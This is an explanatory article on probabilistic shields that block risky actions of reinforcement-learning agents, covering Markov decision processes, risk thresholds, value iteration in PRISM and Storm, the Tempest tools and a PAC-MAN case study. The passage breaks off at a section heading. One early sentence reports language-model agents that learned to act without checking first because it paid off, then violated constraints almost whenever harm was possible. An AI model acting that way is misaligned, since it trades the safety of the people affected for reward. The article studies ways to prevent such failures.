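# Probabilistic shields: limiting the risk of a reinforcement learning agent's actions by model checking

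## What a probabilistic shield does

A probabilistic shield is a program that sits between a learning agent and its environment and blocks actions that are too likely to lead to an accident. It gets these probabilities from a probabilistic model checker, a tool that computes how likely an event is in a mathematical model of the environment. The technique belongs to safe reinforcement learning and combines machine learning with formal verification.

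In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a task by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. Over many attempts, or episodes, the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. To do this it has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know. A common scheme takes a random action at, say, 5% of steps and the action that looks best at all others. This is harmless in a simulator, but some of the random actions will crash a real drone into a wall.

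### Why penalties do not prevent accidents

Subtracting reward for every accident is not enough to keep an agent safe during training, because the agent learns from a penalty only by incurring it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an agent that steers a delivery drone through a grid and must avoid buildings and a second drone. When the agent lost reward for each violation, it eventually learned to avoid collisions, but only after many of them. With a shield, it had no collisions and learned the task in a fraction of the time.

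A penalty does not make the finished policy safe either. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment in which the agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe. The other gives more reward, but at every step the agent may slip into an unsafe state. Despite a strong penalty, the agent without a shield learned a policy that led to a violation in 40.1% of episodes. In another environment, where the agent collects checkpoints close to a gravity well, the figure was 99.2%. They explain that frequent rewards outweighed the rare penalties. *TAP* (2026) describes the same effect in language-model agents. Acting without checking first did harm in only about 10% of training episodes, so it earned more reward on average. On one benchmark, the trained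 agents then violated the constraint in almost every episode where harm was possible.

A still larger penalty would presumably have made Brorholt's agent take the safe road. But nobody knows the right size beforehand, and *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that severe penalties early in training lead agents to overestimate the risk of failure and explore too little.

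A shield blocks risky actions before the agent takes them. To do this, it needs a model of what each action can lead to, which the agent doesn't have.

### The model and the safety property

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, including one initial state; a set of actions; and, for each state s and action a, a probability distribution P(s, a) over next states. This distribution does not depend on how the agent reached s.

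Könighofer and colleagues use a drone in wind as their example. The states of the MDP are the cells of a grid, with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F, and the actions are north, east, south and west. A southwest wind sometimes pushes the drone off course. Cell 4A lies just west of a building that occupies 5A and 5B. If the drone flies north from 4A, it reaches 4B with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it into 5B, where it crashes. A policy chooses an action, or a distribution over actions, based on the current cell or the whole flight so far. Once the policy is fixed, what happens depends only on chance, so a crash within the next ten steps, for example, has a definite probability.

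A safety property defines what counts as an accident by stating that something bad never happens. "The drone never hits a building" can be expressed by marking some cells as bad. Other properties also depend on the past, such as "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". Engineers write these in temporal logic, a formal language with operators like "always" and "next". A program translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that follows the run step by step, stores as much of the past as the property needs, and enters an error state once the run has violated the property. Pairing each state of the MDP with each state of the automaton gives a larger MDP, whose unsafe states are the pairs that contain the error state. Violating the property, however complicated it is, then means reaching an unsafe state in the larger MDP.

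### The classical shield

The first shields for learning agents aimed at absolute safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018), which set out this classical shield, uses a model that lists each action's possible outcomes without their probabilities. The construction treats the environment as an opponent that can pick the worst outcome. An algorithm starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome already in the set, until there are no more to add. The added states are called dangerous. The shield allows an action if and only if none of its possible outcomes is dangerous or unsafe.

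The water tank example shows how early the shield intervenes. The tank holds 100 litres, the inflow can be as high as 2 litres a second while the outflow is zero, and the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

A classical shield has two guarantees. First, no violation ever occurs, because every state outside the dangerous set has at least one action that is certain to keep the agent outside it. Second, the shield blocks no safe action. For each action it blocks, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment that fits the model and in which a violation has positive probability after that action, whatever the agent does afterwards. Both guarantees depend on the model being accurate, so the shield won't stop the drone from flying into a building that is missing from the map.

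The condition "positive probability" causes problems when outcomes are random, because it counts any risk, however small. In cell 4A, flying north and flying east can both end in 5B, so a drone with only these two actions is in a dangerous state, whether the wind blows that way half the time or once in a million flights. Cells from which a run of bad gusts could force a crash in two or three steps are then dangerous too. Suppose the model also includes a rotor that may fail at any moment. Every action in every state then carries some tiny risk, so every state is dangerous and the shield can allow no action. Whether one says that the shield blocks everything or that no shield exists, the drone stays on the ground. Leaving rotor failure out of the model would restore the shield, but its guarantee would then cover only a drone whose rotors never fail.

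### Risk and thresholds

Probabilistic shields keep the probabilities and tolerate a little risk. The risk of an action is the probability of a violation after taking it, if every later choice is the safest one available. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, write it, in slightly different notation, as

$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s') \cdot m_{h-1}(s')$$

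Here h is the horizon, the number of steps ahead that the risk covers. A model checker computes m<sub>h−1</sub>(s′), the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state from s′ within the remaining h − 1 steps. In cell 4A, flying east has risk 1, since both outcomes lie inside the building. Flying north has risk (1 − p) + p · m<sub>h−1</sub>(4B). If p = 0.95 and the drone could fly on from 4B without danger, this risk would be 0.05.

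The definition assumes that the agent makes the safest choices afterwards, which it may well not do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) considers the opposite assumption, that all later decisions are the worst possible. A limit on this worst-case risk would hold whatever the agent did next, but it can leave states with no allowed action. Shields therefore generally assume the safest later choices, even though a limit on the risk of each action then does not limit the total risk of a run.

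The simplest rule allows an action if its risk is at most an absolute threshold λ (also written ε or θ). With λ = 0 and an unlimited horizon, this is the classical shield. When no action in a state meets the threshold, the shield needs a fallback. Pranger and Könighofer allow the action with the lowest risk, or several if they tie. Brorholt and colleagues also allow actions whose risk is within a small margin (0.01 by default) of the lowest. Alternatively, the shield could use a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing.

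Könighofer and colleagues tested three absolute thresholds, with a horizon of 20 steps, on a drone that had to deliver a package past some buildings in wind that displaced it with 5% probability. At λ = 0, the agent flew the long way round and ended with a lower reward. At 0.03 and 0.05, it could pass between the buildings, a little further from the walls than the agent without a shield. The agents with these two thresholds also learned faster and earned more reward than the agent without a shield. Violations during training fell as the threshold fell.

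Jansen and colleagues chose a relative threshold δ, a number between 0 and 1. The shield allows an action a in state s if

$$\delta \cdot \mathrm{risk}(s,a) \le \min_{a'} \mathrm{risk}(s,a')$$

In other words, an allowed action's risk may be at most 1/δ times that of the safest action. A higher δ is stricter, from δ = 0, which blocks nothing, to δ = 1, which allows only the safest actions. The safest action always passes, so this rule needs no separate fallback. That was much of its appeal, since a random environment has states where every action is risky and the shield can only compare their risks.

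Take a state with three actions of risk 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20. With λ = 0.05 the shield allows the actions at 0.02 and 0.03 and blocks the one at 0.20. With δ = 0.5 the limit is twice the lowest risk, 0.04, and the outcome is the same. The agreement is an accident of the numbers, as some other invented states show:

| Risks of the three actions | λ = 0.05 allows | δ = 0.5 allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.20 | 0.02 and 0.03 | 0.02 and 0.03 |
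| 0.001, 0.003, 0.02 | all three | only 0.001 |
| 0, 0.001, 0.20 | 0 and 0.001 | only 0 |
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.90 | only 0.20 (fallback) | 0.20 and 0.30 |

The relative rule is stricter when the agent is nearly safe than when it is in serious danger, which seems the wrong way round for most purposes. If an action with zero risk exists, the rule blocks every action that carries any risk, for any δ above 0. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) also describes δ as hard to tune. An absolute threshold is easier to interpret, but it doesn't determine what to do in a state where every action exceeds it, so the result there depends heavily on the fallback.

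### Keeping safety apart from reward

These definitions don't include rewards. The shield handles safety and the learning algorithm handles performance, so either can change without the other. The same shield works with a new reward function as long as the dynamics and the safety property stay the same.

Modeling only what affects safety also makes the model much smaller. Jansen and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi that earns a reward for each passenger it picks up or drops off. A full model has to record which of these stops the taxi has already made, and the number of combinations doubles with every additional stop. The chance of hitting another car does not depend on this record, so a model checker can work on a safety-relevant model, a smaller MDP that keeps the positions and movements of the cars and leaves out the passengers. For the drone, Könighofer and colleagues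 name the temperature and the destination as features to leave out. Somebody still has to decide which features are irrelevant, and a mistake there weakens the guarantee, just as a wrong probability does.

### Offering a list or replacing a choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is not allowed. Heck and colleagues point out that either kind can be converted into the other. A pre-shield can list the actions that the post-shield would leave unchanged, and a post-shield can replace any action not on the pre-shield's list with one of the safest actions.

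Pre-shielding and post-shielding do differ, however, in how they work with the learning algorithm. Pre-shielding leaves the final decision with the agent. It is easy to add if the algorithm has a "masked" version that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as several popular ones do, but it can be hard to add otherwise. Post-shielding works with almost any algorithm. In a longer version of their paper, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017) note that it even works on an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy, and that the agent needs no information about the shield.

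A post-shield can confuse learning because the agent picks one action, the environment executes another, and it is unclear which one to credit with the reward. Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the action that was carried out. For the blocked action, Alshiekh and colleagues discuss assigning either a penalty or the same reward as its replacement. If it gets the same reward, the agent never learns to avoid unsafe actions. Even with a penalty, the final policy may still include unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases. They also let the agent rank several actions, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. In a 15-by-9 grid with a moving obstacle, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the best path.

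## Computing the risk of an action with a model checker

The formula for the risk of an action contains one unknown, m<sub>h−1</sub>(s′), the lowest probability of a violation within the remaining h − 1 steps. Trying every policy to find it is infeasible, since four actions and 100 states give 4<sup>100</sup> policies even if the choice of action depends only on the current state. A model checker instead uses value iteration, which works backwards from the end of the horizon.

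### Working backwards from the horizon

With no steps left, the agent has violated the property only if it is already in an unsafe state. So m<sub>0</sub> is 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others. With one step left, the safest action is the one whose possible next states have the lowest average value, weighted by their probabilities. This average is m<sub>1</sub>. The same calculation then turns m<sub>1</sub> into m<sub>2</sub>, and so on. For every state s that is not unsafe,

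$$m_k(s) = \min_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s') \cdot m_{k-1}(s')$$

Unsafe states keep the value 1 in every round, since no later action can undo a violation. After h rounds, m<sub>h</sub>(s) is the lowest probability of a violation within h steps from s.

In the last round, the algorithm computes one sum for each action and keeps the smallest. A shield stores all the sums, because they are the risks of the individual actions.

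A drone model with three states is small enough to work through by hand. In *open*, the drone is in open air; in *near*, it is close to a building in strong wind; and *crash* is the unsafe state. From *open*, the drone can hover, which always keeps it in *open*, or advance, which takes it to *near* with probability 0.25 and otherwise leaves it in *open*. From *near*, it can hold its position, which leads to *crash* with probability 0.1 and otherwise keeps it in *near*, or retreat, which leads to *open* with probability 0.6, *near* with probability 0.2, and *crash* with probability 0.2.

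In round 1, holding has the value 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.1, and retreating has the value 0.2, so m<sub>1</sub>(*near*) = 0.1. In round 2, holding has the value 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19, and retreating has the value 0.2 · 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.22. The value of *open* stays 0 because the drone can hover.

| Round (steps left) | Hold, in *near* | Retreat, in *near* | Lowest in *near* | Advance, in *open* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
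| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.0475 |
| 4 | 0.3142 | 0.2476 | 0.2476 | 0.0595 |

With a horizon of 3 and an absolute threshold of λ = 0.05, the shield lets the drone advance, which has a risk of 0.0475. In *near*, neither action meets the threshold, so the fallback is to retreat. With a horizon of 2, the fallback would be to hold, and with a horizon of 4, the shield would block advancing.

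### The query in PRISM and Storm

PRISM and Storm are two widely used probabilistic model checkers. Storm accepts models in several input languages, including PRISM's own. In that language, the drone looks like this:

```
mdp

module drone
  // 0 = open, 1 = near, 2 = crash
  s : [0..2] init 1;

  [hover]   s=0 -> 1 : (s'=0);
  [advance] s=0 -> 0.75 : (s'=0) + 0.25 : (s'=1);
  [hold]    s=1 -> 0.9 : (s'=1) + 0.1 : (s'=2);
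  [retreat] s=1 -> 0.6 : (s'=0) + 0.2 : (s'=1) + 0.2 : (s'=2);
  [end]     s=2 -> 1 : (s'=2);
endmodule

label "crash" = (s=2);
```

Each command gives the name of an action, the states in which it is available, and its outcomes with their probabilities. The primed variable s' is the value of s after the step. The query for the lowest probability of a crash within three steps is

```
Pmin=? [ F<=3 "crash" ]
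```

PRISM's manual page *The P operator* explains the notation. `F` means "eventually", `<=3` limits the number of steps to three, and `Pmin` gives the minimum probability over all policies, while `Pmax` would give the worst-case risk. This model starts in *near*, so Storm returns that state's value, 0.238. The query `Pmax=? [ G<=3 !"crash" ]` gives the highest probability of staying safe, where `G` means "always" and `!` means "not". The answer is 1 − 0.238 = 0.762.

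A shield needs values for all states, but a query normally reports only the value of the initial state. As PRISM's *Filters* page describes, PRISM often computes the others anyway, and a filter makes it print them:

```
filter(printall, Pmin=? [ F<=2 "crash" ])
```

The results are 0 for *open*, 0.19 for *near* and 1 for *crash*. The limit here is 2 because the action takes up the first of the three steps. Inserting these values into the risk formula gives 0.25 · 0.19 = 0.0475 for advancing, as in the table.

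PRISM can also produce a policy that achieves the minimum, but this policy has only one action per state. A shield has to list every action that meets the threshold, and Pranger and Könighofer note that PRISM has no built-in way to export such lists.

### What the calculation costs

In each round, value iteration goes through every transition once, where a transition is a combination of a state, an action and a next state that can follow. With T transitions and a horizon of h steps, the work is therefore proportional to

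$$h \cdot T$$

Doubling the horizon only doubles the work. T is the bigger problem because it grows with the number of states, which can grow exponentially as the model gains detail. A state records the value of every variable, so the number of states is the product of the number of values each variable can take. One robot on a floor with 100 cells has 100 possible positions. Two robots have 10,000 joint positions, and five have 10 billion. In general, k agents with n positions each have n<sup>k</sup> joint positions, and each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states.

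*TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) models a warehouse robot that must not collide with other robots. When the floor was enlarged from 6 shelves to 60, the number of states in the model grew 36-fold, from 5,184 to 186,624.

For a model of this size, looking a few steps further ahead is cheap, but adding another moving robot is not.

### Risk without a horizon

With a finite horizon, h rounds give the exact answer, apart from rounding. If the horizon is unlimited, the query becomes `Pmin=? [ F "crash" ]` and there is no last round. The values m<sub>k</sub> keep rising towards the true risk but never exceed it, because m<sub>k</sub> includes only the violations that happen within k steps. In *near*, they rise from 0.1 to 0.19, 0.238 and 0.2476, approaching 0.25. (In the long run the drone should always retreat, so the true risk x satisfies x = 0.2 + 0.2x.) The result may therefore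 be too low wherever the algorithm stops. This is unsafe for a shield, since an action with a true risk of 0.06 might appear to have a risk of 0.04 and pass a threshold of 0.05.

Model checkers have traditionally stopped when the values hardly change from one round to the next. By default, PRISM stops when the largest relative change is below 10<sup>−6</sup> and reports an error if this takes more than 10,000 rounds, according to its *Solution methods and options* page. But small changes can add up to a large one. In a published test on a model with just 41 states, PRISM returned about 0.19 when the correct probability was 0.5.

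Suppose, for example, that a drone has lost its radio link and is drifting. At each step it crashes with probability 0.0000005, lands safely with the same probability, and otherwise drifts on. A crash and a landing are equally likely, so the true risk of a crash is 0.5. The first round of value iteration gives 0.0000005. A rule that stops when the absolute change is below 10<sup>−6</sup> would stop after that round, with a risk of one in two million. PRISM's relative rule would continue for almost 700,000 rounds and stop at 0.25, half the true risk, unless it first reached the limit on the number of rounds, which would produce an error.

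A shield needs a guaranteed upper bound on the true risk. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) list interval iteration, sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration as the fastest algorithms they know for computing this bound. None of the three is clearly the fastest overall. Linear programming can find the exact risk, but they consider it inefficient in practice.

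Interval iteration runs the calculation a second time from above. This second run starts with the value 1 everywhere except in states where the agent can avoid a violation forever, which get 0. An initial search through the graph of the model finds these states. For the first drone, *open* is one of them, because hovering is always safe. Without this preparation, *open* would start at 1, hovering and advancing would both have the value 1, and no value would ever fall. With it, the two runs close in on the true risk in *near*:

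| Round | From below | From above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.238 | 0.256 |
| 4 | 0.2476 | 0.2512 |
| 5 | 0.24952 | 0.25024 |

The algorithm stops when the gap is small enough, and the shield puts the upper values into the risk formula to get an upper bound on each action's risk. In PRISM, the option `-intervaliter` turns this method on. It can be slow. For the drifting drone, it would take about 14 million rounds to narrow the gap to 10<sup>−6</sup>.

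Sound value iteration approaches the risk from below but also tracks the probability that a run is still undecided, meaning that it has reached neither an unsafe state nor a permanently safe one. After one step, the drifting drone has crashed with probability 0.0000005, and its run is decided with probability 0.000001, a ratio of 0.5. If the drone is still drifting, it is in the same state as before, so the same ratio applies to every later step, and the algorithm finds the crash risk of 0.5 after one round. In a larger model, the ratio differs from state to state. The largest ratio gives an upper bound on the risk that undecided runs can still add, and the smallest gives a lower bound.

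Optimistic value iteration runs ordinary value iteration until the values seem to have settled, then raises them slightly to guess an upper bound. It checks the guess by doing another round from the raised values. If no value goes up, the guess is an upper bound. Otherwise the algorithm goes back to iterating from below and guesses again later. In *near*, a guess of 0.26 leads to 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.26 = 0.252, which is lower, so 0.26 is an upper bound. A guess of 0.24 leads to 0.248, which is higher, so it fails the check. A guess just above 0.0000005 for the drifting drone would also fail.

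The check works because raising the values that go into a round never lowers the values that come out. Ordinary value iteration starts below the guess, so it stays below a second run that starts at the guess. If the second run never rises, the first can never exceed the guess, and neither can the true risk, which is the first run's limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also require that the values in their shield not rise under iteration. They computed these values with interval iteration, on models with up to about 100,000 states.

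### Software for building shields

Tempest, the tool that Pranger and colleagues presented in 2021, extends Storm so that it produces shields directly. The user describes the environment in the modelling language of PRISM-games, a version of PRISM for models with several players, and adds the type of shield and a threshold to the query:

```
<PreSafety, gamma=0.9> <<shield>> Pmax=? [ G<=14 !crash ]
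```

This requests a pre-shield that allows an action if the agent can still avoid a crash for 14 steps with probability at least 0.9. In Tempest, this probability is the action's safety value. It equals 1 minus the risk, so gamma = 0.9 corresponds to an absolute threshold of λ = 0.1. The keyword `PostSafety` requests a post-shield. The output for a pre-shield is a table of the allowed actions in each state with their safety values. For a post-shield, the table gives the action to carry out for each action the agent might choose. Both kinds take the same time to compute.

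Tempest also has a relative threshold, but it compares safety values, whereas Jansen's rule compares risks. Tempest blocks an action if its safety value is below a given fraction of the best safety value in that state. With a fraction of 0.95, if one action has zero risk, Tempest still allows others with a risk of up to 0.05, which Jansen's rule would block. If the safest action has a risk of 0.20, Tempest allows risks of up to 0.24.

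Tempest can also compute risk in stochastic games, where some states belong to the agent and others to an opponent, such as another, unpredictable robot. Value iteration then takes the maximum over the opponent's moves and the minimum over the agent's, so the computed risk holds even against the worst opponent. This is useful when there isn't enough data to estimate how the other robot behaves, but it makes the shield more cautious.

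To use Tempest for training, researchers had to write their own code to read the table and connect it to a learning algorithm. Pranger and Könighofer released TempestPy, a Python library that does this for them. It takes a model in PRISM's language, a safety property and an absolute threshold. The model can be an MDP or a stochastic game, and the horizon can be finite or unlimited. TempestPy computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and stores the results. By default, it uses algorithms with guaranteed bounds, including for games, which Tempest could previously solve only without such a guarantee.

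The library then wraps the shield around the training environment using Gymnasium, a standard Python interface between environments and learning algorithms. At every step, the pre-shield wrapper works out which state of the model the agent is in, looks up the allowed actions, and passes them to the learning algorithm as a mask. A second wrapper applies post-shields. For both wrappers, the user must write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. For a drone, this function might round the exact position to a grid cell and drop the destination. An error in the function would make the shield look up the wrong state, even if the risks in the table are accurate.

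Writing the model is still the hardest part. To let people try shields without writing one, Pranger and Könighofer extended MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds, with slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat, and opponents that patrol or chase the agent. The program writes the PRISM model for these environments automatically, and no translation function is necessary. In one environment, the agent walks along a cliff above lava and slips north or south with probability 0.1. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and no limit on the horizon, the shielded agent earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, the agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In another environment, an opponent tries to catch the agent, and the threshold was 0. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal,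 while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent.

For now, these demonstrations have to use small models because Tempest stores every state individually. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic model checking, which represents large sets of states in compressed form. In *TempestPy*, the library's online guide, Pranger tells users to compile Tempest from source before installing the library. Hamel-De le Court's shield has a separate Gymnasium module, *Probabilistic Shielding*.

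Pranger and Könighofer give no computing times, but Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured some for Tempest on a laptop, with an unlimited horizon. For a frozen lake on which the agent can slip into holes, the average time rose from 0.15 seconds on a 5-by-5 grid to 15.4 seconds on a 50-by-50 grid. For a car on a highway, the time ranged from 0.1 seconds for a shield with 358 table entries to 50 seconds for one with 232,216. The computation runs only once, before training, so even 50 seconds hardly matters. The time depends on more than the size of the model, since the largest lake has 2,500 cells yet took almost a third as long as the largest highway. This is possibly because, without a horizon, the number of rounds depends on how quickly the values settle, and an agent slipping back and forth on the ice may take a long time to reach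 a hole or safety.

### Explaining a shield's decisions

A table with 232,216 entries is too long for anyone to read to find out why the shield blocked an action. Rieder and colleagues therefore explain the shield with small decision trees, which lead to an answer through a few yes-or-no questions. The first tree sorts states into four categories: safe (every action meets the threshold), critical (only some do), dangerous (none does) and unsafe (a violation has already occurred). It might show that a car is in a critical state because the next obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. On request, a second tree shows which actions the shield allows in such states, perhaps only braking if the distance is less than 5 metres. For a blocked action, a third diagram shows the most likely ways it leads to an accident even if all later choices are the safest ones, and includes enough of them for their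 total probability to reach the threshold. For the largest highway, the first tree had 57 nodes and the second about 45 on average, compared with 555 for a single tree that represents the whole shield. The user can help keep the trees small by supplying concepts such as the distance to the nearest car. Rieder and colleagues measured understandability only by the number of nodes and have not yet tested the explanations on people.

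## PAC-MAN and a warehouse: a shield computed before training

The first shield with a relative threshold protected PAC-MAN, the arcade game character who collects dots in a maze while ghosts try to catch him. Könighofer notes in the talk slides *Shield Synthesis for AI* (2019) that no classical shield exists for the original game, which means that no strategy is certain to keep PAC-MAN away from the ghosts. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues therefore limited the probability that the ghosts would catch him in *Shielded Decision-Making in MDPs* (2018). The group's final version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), has a different rule and some new experiments.

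This is an offline shield, so all the model checking happens before the agent plays its first game. The researchers observed the ghosts in small mazes, then built a safety-relevant model of the maze where the agent would play from those observations. They used Storm to compute the risk of each action over the next ten steps and stored the results in a lookup table. During training, the shield looked up the risks for the current state and gave the agent a list of allowed actions.

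### Learning how the ghosts move

A model checker needs the probability of every move a ghost can make. Each ghost has its own habits, so the researchers estimated these probabilities for one ghost at a time, by counting. At each crossing, they recorded which corridor the ghost took and where PAC-MAN was at that moment. His exact position would have split the data into too many cases, so they recorded only his zone relative to the ghost, such as near or far, and north, south, east or west. If h(e, c) is the number of times the ghost took corridor e while PAC-MAN was in zone c, the estimated probability of taking e is

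$$\frac{h(e,c)}{\sum_{e'} h(e',c)}$$

where the sum covers all corridors that leave the crossing. Suppose a ghost reached a crossing 80 times while PAC-MAN was near and to the north, and it went north 60 times, east 12 times and west 8 times. The estimates are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10.

Zones don't depend on a maze's layout, so the same estimates work in mazes where nobody has watched the ghosts. This assumes that a ghost's behavior depends only on the zone, which would be false for a ghost that prepared ambushes at particular corners.

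Jansen and colleagues collected data until more would hardly have changed the estimates. They mention Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to lie from the true probability, as a way to calculate how much data is certainly enough. By this inequality, about 1,060 visits to the same crossing with PAC-MAN in the same zone are enough to estimate one probability to within 0.05 with 99% confidence.

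A later method by Brorholt and colleagues omits this separate phase. It estimates the probabilities while the agent explores, and it recomputes the shield as the estimates improve.

### Leaving out the dots

Like the taxi's passengers, each dot doubles the number of states without affecting the risk. For the classic maze, Jansen and colleagues put the full model at about 10<sup>50</sup> states, far more than any model checker can handle.

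Without the dots, the model has about 10<sup>12</sup> states, fewer by a factor of 10<sup>38</sup>. About 126 dots would produce that difference. The arcade game's power pellets, which let PAC-MAN eat the ghosts for a few seconds, would have to stay in the model.

What remains is the position of each player and whose turn it is. With n positions and m ghosts, this gives

$$(m+1) \cdot n^{m+1}$$

states. With four ghosts, about 180 positions are enough to reach 10<sup>12</sup>. PAC-MAN always moves where he chooses, and then each ghost moves at random according to its estimated probabilities.

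### Checking one situation at a time

A model with 10<sup>12</sup> states is still too large for a computer's memory, so the researchers never built the whole model. For each situation in which PAC-MAN has to choose a direction, they built a model of only the states reachable within the next ten steps, roughly 10<sup>6</sup> of them, and ran Storm on that.

An action has the same risk whether or not the shield is active in later states, because the risks in the shield's table assume the safest later choices, which a relative threshold never blocks. The computer can therefore work through the situations in any order, or several at once on different processor cores. However, it repeats work, since neighbouring situations share most of their possible futures.

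The ten-step horizon also makes distant ghosts irrelevant. If everyone moves one cell per step, a ghost more than 20 cells away cannot meet PAC-MAN within ten steps, so the model can leave it out. If no ghost is within reach, every action has zero risk, so there is nothing to check. Without a horizon, neither shortcut would work, and in many of these mazes a ghost would eventually catch PAC-MAN with probability 1, whatever he did.

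### Treating the ghosts separately

Several ghosts close to PAC-MAN still multiply the number of states. Suppose he and each of four ghosts can reach 30 cells within ten steps. Together they have 30<sup>5</sup>, or about 24 million, joint positions, while PAC-MAN and a single ghost have only 900. Jansen and colleagues therefore computed the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results with the inclusion–exclusion principle. For two ghosts with risks r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub>, the combined risk is

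$$r_1 + r_2 - r_1 r_2$$

This is the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. Risks of 0.1 and 0.2, for example, combine to 0.28.

They justify the formula by saying that collisions with different ghosts are independent. This is true if PAC-MAN follows a fixed route, since each ghost in the model reacts only to him. But r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are each minimums over all policies, and PAC-MAN can follow only one policy, which may not be the best against both ghosts.

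Suppose PAC-MAN is in the middle of a long corridor without side exits, with a ghost four cells away on each side. Both ghosts always advance at his speed, so they will catch him within a few steps whatever he does. But a single ghost would never catch him, because he could run away from it, even if he had to turn round after a first step in the wrong direction. Both actions therefore have zero risk from each ghost considered alone, and the combined risk is calculated as zero too.

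This error matters at the entrance to the corridor, because no shield could save PAC-MAN once he is inside. Suppose he stands at a junction with one ghost right behind him. To the east is the corridor, with a second ghost coming towards him. To the north, a third ghost would catch him with probability 0.02. If he enters the corridor, he can escape the ghost behind him or the one in the north by running on, and the ghost ahead by turning back to the junction. The risk of entering is therefore zero for each ghost separately, so the relative rule allows only actions with zero risk. It blocks the way north, and PAC-MAN has to enter the corridor, where he is trapped. An absolute threshold of 0.05 would at least have allowed both directions.

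The same problem exists in aviation. *Decomposition methods for optimized collision avoidance with multiple threats* (2011) notes that a manoeuvre resolving a conflict with one aircraft may cause one with another. Because a joint MDP would be too large, it evaluates several ways to handle multiple threats using strategies computed for a single threat.

### Results in the mazes

PAC-MAN earned 10 points for each dot and lost 1 point for each step. It won and earned another 500 points if it collected all the dots, and it lost 500 points if it was caught. Either event ended the episode.

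The agent learned by approximate Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term value of each action from a few features of the state. There were only three features here: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision with a ghost was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. At 5% of steps, the agent chose a random action. Jansen and colleagues report these averages over 300 training episodes:

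| Maze | Ghosts | Model-checking calls | Time (seconds) | Score without shield | Score with shield | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 584 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 1,072 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 3,681 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 19,941 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

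In the smallest maze, the shield raised the win rate from 4% to 84%. In the largest, the agent never won with or without the shield, but the shield still kept PAC-MAN alive for longer. Practically every episode there ended with a loss of 500 points, so PAC-MAN must have collected more than 80 dots on average to reach a score of 339.9 with the shield. Without it, he must have collected only about 37 dots, plus one for every ten steps he took.

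Jansen and colleagues attribute the defeats in the two largest mazes to the shield's ten-step horizon, which they consider too short to keep three or four ghosts from encircling PAC-MAN. Treating the ghosts separately may also have contributed, since it can miss the danger of encirclement. All the shields had the same horizon and treated the ghosts separately, so we cannot separate the two causes using these results.

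The comparison probably favours the shield because the agent was so simple, and a more capable agent might gain less from a shield. The tested agent had no feature describing a ghost two corners away, so it could hardly learn to plan around one.

The computing times are for a single processor core. The largest maze took about five and a half hours, or under two hours on four cores. Calls averaged less than 0.2 seconds in every maze, so the total time depended mainly on the number of calls. Under 0.2 seconds is very fast for a model with a million states, and many of the models were probably much smaller.

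In the first version of their paper, Jansen and colleagues also tested the trained agents over ten games per maze. In a 6-by-5 maze with one ghost, the agent with the shield won all ten games and the agent without it won three. In the 9-by-7 maze, the shielded agent won eight games and the unshielded agent won one.

The results during training differ between the versions. For the 9-by-7 maze, the first version gives win rates of 0.08 without the shield and 0.52 with it. One possible reason for the difference is that the rule in the first version compared safety values, as Tempest does, while the rule in the final version compares risks. For the two largest mazes, however, the scores and win rates are identical to the last digit, so they apparently come from the same runs, made before the rule changed. Neither version gives the value of δ used in the experiments, which makes the results hard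 to reproduce.

### Shielding only the busiest crossings

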